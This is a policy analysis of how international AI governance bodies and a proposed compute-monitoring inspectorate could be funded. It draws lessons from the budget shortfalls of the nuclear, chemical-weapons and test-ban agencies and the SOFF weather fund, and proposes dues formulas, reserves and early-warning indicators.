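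The report also lists 21 people who supported the panel:

| Where they work | People | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| United Nations University | 3 | Editing and help with drafting |
| Five other UN bodies | 9 | Rapporteurs |

The list has 21 names, including the under-secretary-general who runs the digital office, and it doesn't show how much time anyone spent on the panel. Several of these people have other jobs, so the list could easily amount to fewer than ten full-time posts. Two of them worked on fundraising and logistics.

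Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly in June that the April retreat in Madrid had been vital to finishing the report. "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please," he said (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). Such meetings probably cost little. Assuming travel and lodging cost $5,000 a person, a retreat for forty people would cost $200,000.

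Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report doesn't list how much each donor gave or on what conditions, and doesn't separate money from help in kind. They don't allege that any donor influenced the findings, but their complaint is fair. A panel that gets 80% of its money from one government is much more exposed to donor influence than one with four equal donors, and outsiders can't tell which describes the UN panel. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

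According to the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel took these figures from published estimates. It has no right to ask a company or a government for data, so it will miss any secret data centre that the published estimates leave out. The United Nations says that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and that the Dialogue isn't a regulatory body either.

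The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. In its statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union called it critical that the panel could work free of outside pressure. The EU offered no money for this in the statement, though Germany and Spain were already donors.

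### The UN's own shortage of cash

In January 2026 António Guterres warned that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse". It would be in serious trouble unless members, above all the United States, paid their dues in full and on time or changed its financial rules, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. Those rules make a shortage worse because the UN has to credit unspent money back to its members, even when it went unspent because they hadn't paid. Members had just approved a budget of $3.4 billion for 2026, $270 million less than the year before. The United States had promised $2 billion for humanitarian relief, but the UN can't use that money to pay officials in New York.

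The UN kept operating, and its leaders' week went ahead in September. The panel delivered its report on schedule, and there is no good evidence that the shortage delayed its work.

The office that supports the panel was short of money well before 2026. In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million to start implementing the Pact for the Future, the agreement that led to both AI bodies. Member states approved $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD. The UN's budget advisers had decided that the new digital office could start with posts converted from other uses (CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*). The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* describes an office with "only a handful of posts" that relies heavily on donations. The General Assembly told the panel to work within existing resources,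 so any cut to those resources could also reduce the panel's funding.

The rapporteurs are less exposed to under-resourcing than they appear, because six of the nine work for UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union or the UN's industrial development agency, which have their own budgets. But those agencies also need money, and any of them could recall its staff.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries when governments negotiated the panel, says in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the shortage also leads UN bodies to compete for shrinking donations, fight over who is responsible for AI and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Because of this rivalry, governments didn't want the digital office to run the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies, but the digital office ended up coordinating it.

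The UN's AI panel may face similar funding problems to its climate panel, the IPCC, which also relies on voluntary contributions. The IPCC wrote to its members in July 2025 asking for more money, and has cut staff travel and frozen a vacant post in its secretariat. It has these problems even though it has existed since 1988 and almost every government uses its work.

### Fast to start, easy to leave

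The table sets what governments announced for each body beside what existed in late 2026.

| Body | Announced | Functioning | Power or data on compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of institutes | Common methods for testing models | Ten members, three joint tests, one guidance document | None |
| British institute | £360m over several years | About 100 staff, roughly £60m a year | None |
| American centre | $27m requested, $100m a year in a bill | $10m a year, an acting head, no public reports | None |
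| EU AI Office | About 140 staff | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand training compute for models sold in the EU |
| UN scientific panel | A report every year | A preliminary report, with the first full one due in 2027 | Published estimates only |
| UN Global Dialogue | An annual meeting | One meeting held | None |

There is a good case for keeping such bodies inexpensive and loosely organized. The UN panel produced a report ten months after the resolution that created it, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports. The institutes changed their network's name and purpose without having to amend a treaty. Curl adds that members of a loose network don't need consensus, since a government that disagrees about priorities can fund what it thinks matters. This arrangement probably also helped keep the United States in the network. Its administration rejects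 global control of AI and might well have left a network that charged dues, but membership in this one costs it only some travel.

The drawback of this freedom is that nobody is obliged to contribute. Curl noted in 2024 that the network lacked formal procedures for coordination, and two years later it still has no common fund. The panel will need donors again in 2027, and Germany, Japan and Spain are free to stop giving. The General Assembly can also reconsider both UN bodies' mandates in its 2027–28 session. According to Oweke, that review is the only built-in chance to give them more power, but the Assembly could also use it to let them lapse.

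A shortfall is also harder to see when members don't owe dues. The chemical weapons agency could tell its members exactly how much money was missing when the United States didn't pay. The network lost information when the American AI centre stopped publishing, but it had no right to that information, so the loss wasn't recorded as a debt.

For the work these bodies do now, the advantages seem to outweigh the risks. If a donor drops out, the next report may be thinner or a few months late, which governments can tolerate. A delay in inspections would be more serious because a developer could complete a large training run in 100 days while the inspectors waited for a donor. A network like the present one could agree on how to count training compute and what a declaration should contain, and the AI Office's documentation rules would be a good starting point. Checking the declarations would need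 staff whose salaries don't depend on each year's donations.

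## Why capacity falls short, and how a joint body could be funded

A compute monitor could pay permanent inspectors only if no single government could cut off its income. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies lack that protection. Monitoring bodies also run short of resources other than money. The table compares the main cases and adds the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund that has helped poor countries build and run weather stations since July 2022.

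| Body | Main income | Largest payer's share | Reserve | Main cause of the gap | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTBTO | Assessed contributions | United States, about 22% | Unclear | Slow construction, then neglected upkeep | 28 stations uncertified, about 100 due for new equipment |
| IAEA | Assessed contributions and donations | United States, 25% | €15m, 12 days | Refused access in Iran, with late payment a growing threat | Iran's enriched uranium unchecked; cash almost ran out |
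| OPCW | Assessed contributions, with donations for Syria | United States, 22% | €8m, 36 days | Late payment | Operations paused from 1 December 2026 |
| BIS | US federal budget | United States, 100% | Not applicable | Workload growing faster than budget | Checks in China left open for months or years |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Four donors, borrowed staff | Not published | None known | No clear gap yet | First report delivered on time |
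| SOFF | Twelve donors | Norway, 22% | $46m in cash, much of it already promised | Slow construction | 3 surface stations ready, against a target of 55 |

### Five causes that need different remedies

Slow construction can hold a network back even when the money has arrived. By the end of 2025, SOFF's donors had deposited $133.4 million, all that was due by then, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). The organisations doing the work had received $88.7 million of it and spent $42.2 million. Yet SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) lists only three surface stations built or repaired, and none of the three planned upper-air stations, which launch weather balloons. In Solomon Islands, crews first had to clear unexploded munitions from the Second World War. In Mozambique, a 15-metre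 building turned out to shade a planned site. Data centres already have roads, power and technicians, so a compute monitor should be able to install its instruments faster once owners let it in.

The effects of neglected upkeep appear years later and win less sympathy. In Eco-Business' *We really are going blind*, an ocean researcher named Findlay says that routine long-term observations "are not 'sexy' science" and that British funding for them has fallen in real terms. SOFF expects that sustaining its stations in all 77 of the poorest countries and small island states will take another $50 million a year, which is more than it spent in its first three and a half years. The obvious remedy is to save for replacements from the year of purchase. A compute monitor with $60 million of instruments that last five years should set aside $12 million a year.

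Late payment can stop an otherwise sound organisation. The UN began 2026 with no cash reserves, and by the end of April its members owed $2.8 billion in regular dues, against a regular budget of $3.45 billion for the year (Hindustan Times, *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*, 2026). In July officials feared the UN would run out of money by the end of August, even though the General Assembly had changed a funding procedure to help (Louis, *UN risks going broke by August end*, 2026). China then finished paying its dues of more than $641 million, but in early September the United States, which owed about $5 billion in total, was still processing a payment of $725 million towards the regular budget (Mosquera, *ONU confirma que China pagó su deuda*, 2026).

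In the chemical weapons agency's budget decision, OPCW (2025), member governments formally recognised the "negative consequences" of late payment for the agency's operations. A year later the agency had to pause its work.

A reserve is less able to fix a shortfall when the workload grows faster than the budget, because no one owed the missing money. Governments have given both the chemical weapons agency and BIS more work without a matching increase in funds. A treaty could make the budget rise automatically with the number of declared sites. But the nuclear agency's members declined to follow its existing inflation formula for 2026 and 2027, so an automatic rule would need protection against being set aside in the same way.

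No funding rule can deal with refused access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency found in Iran. The treaty has to set out what happens if a government closes its data centres to inspectors.

### Curl's cost estimates

Curl's 2024 primer reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what a new one for AI would cost. The estimates depend almost entirely on its job:

| Function | Estimated cost per year |
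| --- | --- |
| Building scientific consensus | $5m–$50m |
| Coordinating policy | $50m–$500m |
| Enforcing standards | $50m–$500m |
| Managing systemic risks and responding to crises | $100m–$1bn |
| Joint research | $1bn–$10bn |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1bn–$10bn |

A compute monitor would mainly enforce standards. The range of $50 million to $500 million is so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong. The budgets of all three treaty bodies in the first table fall within it, from about $91 million for the chemical weapons agency to about $485 million for the nuclear agency. This doesn't independently confirm the range, because the range is based on the budgets of existing organisations.

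Nobody seems to have published a more detailed cost estimate since. The hypothetical inspectorate's 2,000 visits a year would cost about $125 million at the nuclear agency's rates, not including a secure laboratory and its chips. A budget of $200 million is therefore a reasonable guess for planning.

### Testing the funding principles

One of the five principles Curl proposes for funding such a body is that dues should align the interests of the organisation and its members. The International Maritime Organization charges each member by the tonnage of its merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by its share of trade, so the members that benefit most pay most. The three treaty bodies base dues mainly on national income, so we can't tell from their record whether charging by benefit would work for a monitor.

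I expect charging members by compute to work less well than the shipping equivalent, if only because the largest payers would benefit less. Countries with many ships gain a lot from common shipping rules, whereas a country with many AI chips would get the most inspections and, if it also had good satellites, would learn the least from inspections of other countries. Charging by compute may still be fair, since big chip owners create most of the work, but the largest member won't see its bill as payment for a service.

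Another principle is to be flexible with members that can't pay and penalise those that won't. During Greece's debt crisis in 2011, the European physics laboratory CERN temporarily suspended the country's fees instead of expelling it. The UN took away Lebanon's vote in 2023 for non-payment. These tools suit members that are in financial trouble or badly want to keep their vote. The United States wasn't in either position in the 2000s, when it lost its vote at the test-ban organisation. Some states had even left dues for Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings unpaid since 1995, according to United Nations (2024).

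Curl also argues that the organisation should be able to do its core work without voluntary contributions. The World Health Organization (WHO) gets over 75% of its budget from such contributions, and some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. The nuclear agency doesn't meet Curl's standard, because 23% of its planned verification spending depends on donors, and neither does the chemical weapons agency's work in Syria.

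The principle is sound but doesn't go far enough. The chemical weapons agency paused its operations because assessed contributions, the supposedly reliable part of its income, didn't arrive. A compute monitor should also be able to operate for a year without its largest assessed contribution.

Curl recommends rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for earmarked donations. Each project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could pay more than a set share, and the organisation would decide in advance which conditions it accepts. The chemical weapons agency's new laboratory, with more than fifty governments contributing, would probably have met these rules easily. The UN's AI panel hasn't published enough about its four donors for anyone to tell whether it would.

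Such rules limit donors' influence without bringing in more money. In November 2026 Germany gave the chemical weapons agency €1.4 million for specific purposes, according to El Balad. Danish and Spanish gifts that month brought the total to about €2.5 million, an eighth of the missing €20 million. The pause would probably have gone ahead even if all three gifts had come without conditions.

The remaining principle is that the organisation should earn some of its own income. The International Organization for Standardization gets nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on its standards. The International Telecommunication Union covered 20.9% of its 2024 budget with charges such as filing fees for radio frequencies. None of the treaty monitors has tried to rely on fees, so the evidence comes from organisations that charge for things their customers want.

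### Sharing the bill by AI compute

Suppose three members hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the AI compute covered by a treaty and split the monitor's $200 million annual budget in the same proportions. They owe $120 million, $50 million and $30 million. If the largest member pays nothing for a year, the monitor loses 7.2 months of income (0.6 × 12).

The actual split could be even more lopsided. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers. If contributions were based on that share, the United States would owe $150 million, or nine months of the body's income.

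Charging by compute also gives members a reason to hide chips from the organisation that counts them, but the incentive is small. If the three members had ten million similar chips between them, each chip would add $20 a year to the bill, while its purchase price is around $31,000. A state that hides chips will therefore almost certainly have other reasons for doing so.

A cap on each member's share would make the monitor less dependent on one payer. With a cap of 40%, the largest member owes $80 million. The other two cover the $40 million shortfall in proportion to their compute, so their bills rise by half, to $75 million and $45 million. With three members, the cap can't be lower than a third. A cap of 22%, like the UN's, requires at least five members.

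The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) narrows the gap between its members' bills differently. According to IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027*, members share the first 70% of the budget equally and divide the rest according to a scale. Suppose the compute monitor had ten members, eight of which shared the last 15% of compute equally. Each member would pay $14 million as its equal part, and the largest would pay another $36 million for its compute, for a total of $50 million. Each of the eight smallest would owe about $15 million, four times what it would owe if bills were based on compute alone, and some of them would surely stay out.

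The next table compares the three arrangements, assuming that spending is even through the year and that all the other members pay in full on 1 January.

| Arrangement | Largest member owes | Income lost if it pays nothing for a year | Reserve needed if it pays on 1 October | Rise in others' dues if it leaves for good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three members, dues by compute | $120m | 7.2 months | $70m | 150% |
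| Three members, 40% cap | $80m | 4.8 months | $30m | 67% |
| Ten members, 70% shared equally | $50m | 3 months | None | 33% |

A reserve equal to the largest member's annual share would cover a full year if that member didn't pay. Without a cap, the reserve would need to be $120 million. If members built it up over five years, they would pay an extra $24 million a year, or 12% of the budget. With the 40% cap, they would pay an extra $16 million a year.

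Under this rule, reserves would have covered most or all of the money the real agencies were missing. The chemical weapons agency would have had €17.6 million in reserve instead of €8 million, leaving €2.4 million of the missing €20 million uncovered, or about eleven days' spending. The nuclear agency would have had about €110 million towards the €124.2 million unpaid at the end of 2025. The test-ban organisation would have had about $31 million, enough to cover its whole estimated shortfall of $22 million. These comparisons assume that each reserve was full when the shortfall began, which it wouldn't be after a previous bad year.

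If the largest member never comes back, the reserve gives the others a year to agree on a new scale of dues. They might accept dues a third higher, but it's hard to believe they would accept dues two and a half times as high. A monitor that relies on one member for 60% of its income therefore probably couldn't survive losing that member, however large its reserve.

### Fees, advance payment and penalties

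Curl suggests that states could require AI companies to buy audits from the new organisation. About 45 companies paying $200,000 each would bring in roughly $10 million a year, only 5% of a $200 million budget. If 500 data centres each paid $200,000 a year instead, the organisation would receive $100 million. For a site with 10,000 H100s, the fee would be less than 0.1% of the chips' price of about $310 million.

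A fee on chip sales would be easier to collect because few companies make the chips. If five million were sold a year, a fee of $40 on each would cover the entire budget. But the income would rise and fall with the chip market, and governments could stop companies from handing over the money, much as they now withhold dues.

Fees work best when the payer needs something in return. SOFF's founders considered charging businesses that use weather data, but dropped the idea because the data is free to everyone and companies have no reason to pay. A compute monitor could make payment a condition of operating a data centre, though national governments would have to enforce that condition.

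SOFF is also trying to raise several years' money at once through a planned "impact bond". Investors would provide cash early, backed by donors' long-term promises, with contributions tied to independently verified results. The fund is seeking $200 million by the end of 2026, according to IISD. In February its steering committee was still exploring the legal vehicle needed to issue bonds, so the plan has no track record. A compute monitor could use the same method to buy a laboratory before all the contributions had arrived. But investors would want to be sure that governments would keep their promises, and the recent record of unpaid dues would give them reason to doubt it.

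Members could also deny information to those that don't pay. Curl mentions suspending scientific reports, model evaluations and emergency assistance. This would put real pressure on a country without its own satellites, but much less on the United States or China. A government that no longer received findings about its rivals would also have a good excuse to stop admitting inspectors.

### Paying for data that arrives

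The most interesting device, and the centre of SOFF's design, is support for weather stations in three stages. A country first works with an experienced foreign weather service to identify which stations it needs to build or repair, then gets a grant to do so. Once a station is sharing data internationally, SOFF pays part of its running costs every year, as long as the station meets the standard.

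SOFF's founding plan sets that payment at an average of 75% of operating and maintenance costs. At the end of each year, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) checks what share of the expected data each station delivered. Payment is per station, so a country can be paid before its whole network works. Quarterly results give the country time to repair a failing station before the annual check.

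By the end of 2025 no station had received such a payment, so the idea is still untested. There are some early signs that the grants work, such as in Rwanda, where the number of stations meeting the standard rose from one to four. But nearly 90% of the required observations were still missing across the 77 countries in July 2026, according to WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026).

At SOFF, where nobody owes dues, a shortage of money also leads to delays for countries. Donors have paid everything they had signed up to pay by the end of 2025, so there are no arrears. But in February 2025 the steering committee postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia for lack of resources, and it approved them a year later. SOFF says it needs another $150 million by 2027 to help 27 more countries. A fund can lack money for new projects while money committed to old ones is still unspent. At the end of 2025,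 the organisations carrying out SOFF's projects held $46.6 million that they hadn't spent, because building was going slowly.

A body monitoring compute could pay host countries in the same way for each power meter or network sensor that delivered usable data. This would help poorer hosts that want to cooperate but struggle with maintenance, as some hosts of the test-ban network's auxiliary stations do. The payments would do little to deter deliberate concealment, because a government hiding a training run on billions of dollars' worth of chips would readily give up the few thousand dollars it received for a meter.

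### Is lack of money only a symptom?

A more basic objection is that governments fund the organisations they value and will find a way around any funding rule for those they don't. Curl largely agrees that money isn't the main obstacle to an AI body that enforces standards. Countries that control the chip supply chain have little reason to give power to an international organisation when they can write export controls with a few allies.

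American spending fits this argument rather well, since the United States was evidently willing to spend money on checks that it controlled. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget by $215 million, more than the $200 million that the entire compute monitor would cost. At the same time, the United States owed the chemical weapons agency about €14 million.

But unpaid dues are a poor measure of what a government thinks of a particular agency. One account in the US budget pays American dues to the UN, its specialised agencies and the chemical weapons agency, according to the Better World Campaign. A dispute about the UN as a whole can therefore cut off money for chemical inspections that few people in Washington object to. That would help explain why, as Stricker noted, the State Department praised two verification agencies while their American funding was reportedly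 limited. The shared account also means that several organisations can run short at once, so they can't count on lending to each other.

Other governments sometimes make up the difference. After the United States withdrew from the WHO, the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, adding $90 million a year, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. This took political will, but the bill was also manageable. If a partner paying 60% of the three-country compute monitor's budget left, the other two members would need far more political will to replace its share.

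The objection is therefore strongest when applied to creating the monitor and securing access for inspectors. No reserve will persuade the United States or China to join. Once a monitor exists, though, funding rules largely determine how much damage one unwilling member can do to the rest. With a reserve equal to the American share, the chemical weapons agency's 2026 shortage would have lasted days instead of months, even if US policy had not changed.

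The rules need political support, so there is good reason to put them in the founding treaty. Members are likely to be most generous just after agreeing that the organisation matters, before anyone has fallen behind on payments. The nuclear agency's members still have not enlarged its reserve, even after a cash crisis.

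## Indicators that show a shortfall early

A reserve or a cap on dues helps only if members notice in time that money is running short. The chemical weapons agency's members heard about the December 2026 pause eight days before it began, although dues had been arriving late for more than a year. A compute monitor's members would need figures that worsen well before inspections stop. Existing agencies already collect nearly all the data for these, but they publish much of it too late or in a form that makes the shortfall hard to see.

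### Nine numbers to watch

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions collected by mid-year | Dues received by 30 June ÷ dues owed for the year | The agency's list of payments | Old debts; members that always pay in autumn |
| Months of cash in hand | Cash free to spend ÷ average monthly spending | Bank balances | Payments about to arrive |
| Largest payer's share | Largest member's dues ÷ all dues | Scale of assessments | Whether that member pays on time |
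| Voluntary share of core work | Donations for verification ÷ planned spending on verification | Programme budget | Dues that never arrive |
| Vacancy rate | Empty posts ÷ approved posts | Personnel records | Posts that members never approved |
| Equipment past its planned life | Instruments older than planned ÷ all instruments | Inventory | The actual condition of the equipment |
| Inspections done against plan | Visits completed ÷ visits planned by that date | Inspection reports | Which sites inspectors skipped |
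| Data availability | Data received ÷ data expected | Headquarters' servers | Sites that have no instruments |
| Coverage of estimated compute | Compute at monitored sites ÷ outside estimate of all compute under the treaty | The register and independent counts | Sites that nobody has found |

The largest payer's share of funding and the share that is voluntary both change slowly. They indicate how much damage a missed payment would do, so members can act on them before anyone misses one. The age of equipment can also reveal a coming shortfall years ahead. At the test-ban organisation, more than a third of the stations were due for new equipment while the data was still arriving reliably.

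The share of contributions collected by mid-year and the months of cash on hand give a few months' warning. Vacancies tend to rise only after managers have frozen hiring, which is too late to give early warning of a cash problem but still early enough to warn of a fall in inspections. A drop in inspections, data availability or coverage only confirms that monitoring has already suffered, although a steady decline in coverage is a good reason to expect a worse figure next year.

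Members need both early and late indicators because the two can move in opposite directions. In 2025 the test-ban organisation collected a smaller share of its dues than in 2024, but it filled vacancies and gained staff, so anyone watching only the staffing figures would have thought it was getting stronger.

Months of cash must count only money that is free to spend. The IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) lists €931.4 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024, enough to cover the regular budget for about two years. Yet eleven months later the agency was warning of a cash shortage. Much of the money was reserved for technical cooperation projects and other purposes chosen by donors, and roughly €88 million was dues that members had paid in advance, mostly for the following year.

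Collection and cash are linked. If an agency spends evenly through the year, starts with nothing but its reserve and receives no more money after 30 June, then on that date:

months of cash = 12 × (share of dues collected + reserve as a share of the budget − 0.5)

An agency that has collected 65% of its dues and holds a reserve worth 10% of its budget has three months of funding left. With a reserve of 3%, it has a little over two.

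### What the nuclear agency's earlier figures showed

The nuclear agency warned about its liquidity in November 2025, more than six months before Grossi said when the money would run out. The accounts published that July had shown little sign of trouble. Members had paid 97% of their 2024 dues and owed €48.8 million for that year and earlier ones, or 11.5% of the annual assessment. The agency reminded them in one sentence that late payment could create a liquidity risk. By the end of 2025, the unpaid amount was two and a half times as large.

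Even the €48.8 million was easy to overlook, because the accounts give a net figure of €21.5 million for unpaid assessed contributions. Accountants presumably wrote down old debts they doubt will be paid, but a manager who has to pay salaries needs to know the full amount.

The 97% collection rate was correct, but it was for the end of December, when collection looks best. According to the IAEA, its cash balance rose in 2024 mainly because it received donations during the year and collected a lot of dues near the end. An agency's annual accounts can therefore look healthy even if it was desperately short of cash in September.

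The IAEA's *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025) had more timely data, giving the status of members' contributions as of 12 September, two months before the warning. The IAEA bills members once a year, so apart from small currency effects, the total they owe cannot rise between September and December. Since €124.2 million was still unpaid at the end of December, at least that much must have been unpaid in September.

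The poor list in September didn't necessarily warrant an alarm. The September 2024 list probably looked poor too, because so much of that year's money came late, and no crisis followed. A figure for one date is useful mainly when members can compare it with the same date in earlier years, preferably for each large payer separately.

Some popular measures would have given no early warning of the agency's cash shortages. It used 99.9% of its operational regular budget in 2023, when Grossi warned that it was about to run out of money, and 98.2% in 2024, when its finances were sound. It used 99.8% in 2025, the year of his next warning. Three years are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that budget use can stay high during a cash shortage. In early May 2026, the European Union praised the 2025 figure and said it was reassured that the agency's overall financial health was stable, despite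 its concern about unpaid dues. Grossi issued another warning about five weeks later.

Counting the members that have paid is also misleading. The European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) says that more than half of them hadn't paid by June, but the formula above suggests that the agency had received, or expected to receive, about 59% of the money. Grossi forecast that cash would last until mid-August, which is enough to cover 62.5% of a year's spending, and the reserve accounts for about 3.4 points of that. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that nothing else was left over from 2025.

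### Warnings that no shutdown followed

No shutdown followed Grossi's warnings in 2023 and June 2026 or the UN's in January and July 2026. Of the organisations that gave such warnings, only the chemical weapons agency announced a general pause in its operations.

That record could mean that officials exaggerate, or that their warnings work because members pay when they hear that the money is about to run out. The 2023 case fits the second explanation well, since members responded and the next year was calm. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody knows what members would have paid without the warning.

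Members should accept quite a few false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a few letters and a meeting, while missing a real shortfall can mean losing months of inspections. But they will probably listen less each time, especially if the person giving the warning is also asking for a bigger budget. Fixed trigger levels would help. If members agree in advance to meet whenever the agency has less than three months' cash, nobody has to persuade them that this year's warning is serious.

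### When the work grows faster than the inspectorate

Coverage can fall even if every member pays on time. If the amount of work and the capacity to do it both grow at steady rates:

coverage after t years = starting coverage × (capacity growth factor ÷ workload growth factor)^t

If the number of sites grows by 30% a year and the inspectorate stays the same size, coverage falls to about 46% of its starting level after three years (1 ÷ 1.3³).

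The 30% is an assumption. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, estimates from only ten observations that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch says the rate is uncertain. The table shows how that rate and some lower ones would affect an inspectorate that starts with 200 inspectors.

| Growth in workload each year | Share of starting coverage left after three years | Inspectors needed to keep up |
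| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75% | 266 |
| 30% | 46% | 439 |
| 100% | 12.5% | 1,600 |
| 230% (3.3-fold) | 3% | about 7,200 |

The last row is far too pessimistic as a staffing forecast. Epoch's figure describes the compute at the largest single site at any given time, and the number of sites may be growing much more slowly. The number of chips also grows more slowly than the compute, because each newer chip does more calculations.

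The number of checks a site needs grows much more slowly than its number of chips. To have a 95% chance of catching an owner who has removed or swapped 1% of a site's chips, inspectors need to check about 300 chosen at random (0.99^300 ≈ 5%), whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. The number of sites is therefore a better guide to inspectors' workload than the amount of compute. But an agency that kept visiting the same sites while new and larger ones opened elsewhere could still see its coverage of compute fall almost as fast as in the last row.

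Budgets can also lag behind construction. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the chemical weapons and test-ban agencies budget two years at a time. A compute monitor that did the same might have to inspect sites in the second year where construction had not begun when members approved the budget. The monitor should therefore report the number of sites under construction alongside its coverage.

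### Counting data centres from outside

An agency that measured coverage against its own register would always score close to 100%, because the register lists only the sites it knows about. Someone outside the agency therefore has to estimate the total number of sites.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders can do this. Epoch's researchers look for new sites in company announcements, news reports and satellite images. An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but it usually has rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Sharper images, which Epoch buys, show the individual fans.

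The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into an estimate of power, since almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat:

power for computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. In Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers on a Google building and measured their fans. Using a model, they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

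Researchers then estimate the number of chips from the power. A server also contains processors, memory and network equipment, so for many chip types Epoch multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover the whole server. A building with 100 megawatts for computers would hold about 57,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt. Researchers infer the type of chip from what the company was buying about three months before the site opened, and convert the total into the equivalent number of H100s.

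These estimates are useful but far from exact. Epoch reckons that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Researchers who misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Many sites below 100 megawatts never make the news, and together they may hold a significant share of the world's compute.

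Satellite images alone can't show the world's total AI compute, because nobody can add up sites they haven't found. Epoch therefore estimates the total from chip sales. On 3 December 2026, its database of sites covered an estimated 46% of that total, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. (This figure is unrelated to the 46% in the growth example.) A monitor that inspected every site in the database might be watching less than a third of the world's AI compute or more than three-quarters.

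A single coverage figure means little with so much uncertainty. The trend is more reliable, as long as the same people calculate it the same way each year, because a constant error affects every year alike.

A second, independent count would help even more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications aren't enough and that satellite images could support future AI agreements. But the study isn't an independent count, because it draws on Epoch's database and its author contributed to that project. A monitor could reasonably pay two unconnected groups to make estimates and publish both.

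### What happened to health security scores in the pandemic

The nine indicators should probably be reported separately, although ministers could read a single combined score more quickly. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, combines measures in a similar way to score 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and COVID-19 put those scores to the test within months.

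In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared two measures of health preparedness with countries' early experience of COVID-19. One was the index, and the other was an evaluation that outside experts carry out with the World Health Organization. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, but neither correlated much with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died. Two indicators can evidently agree because they measure the same things, even if those things don't decide the outcome.

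The correlation between index scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that in the main EU countries and Britain, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

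Two larger studies designed to make the comparison fairer had conflicting results. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. They first adjusted for factors governments can do little about, such as population age, altitude and season, then tested whether 12 measures of preparedness could explain the remaining differences in infections or in deaths per infection. None had a meaningful association with either, but higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

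*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion with 183 countries. The researchers used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, because many countries failed to record COVID-19 as the cause. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Before this adjustment for age, the index had a weak positive correlation with deaths. Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for income.

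Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index in their main analysis. Hindsight could have influenced that edition, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. A more serious problem is that the link disappeared when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist. They point out that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, which are least complete in poorly prepared countries. This defence is plausible, though some of them work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit linked to the index.

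Even their favourable result, a correlation of −0.39, means that the score accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States had the highest score of all but only the 41st-lowest death ratio among 57 rich countries. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, adds that the index predicted deaths well for countries with land borders but not for islands. Jamaica and Fiji had virtually eliminated the virus by June 2020 despite ranking among the least prepared, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*. The index gave little weight to how much more easily islands could close their borders.

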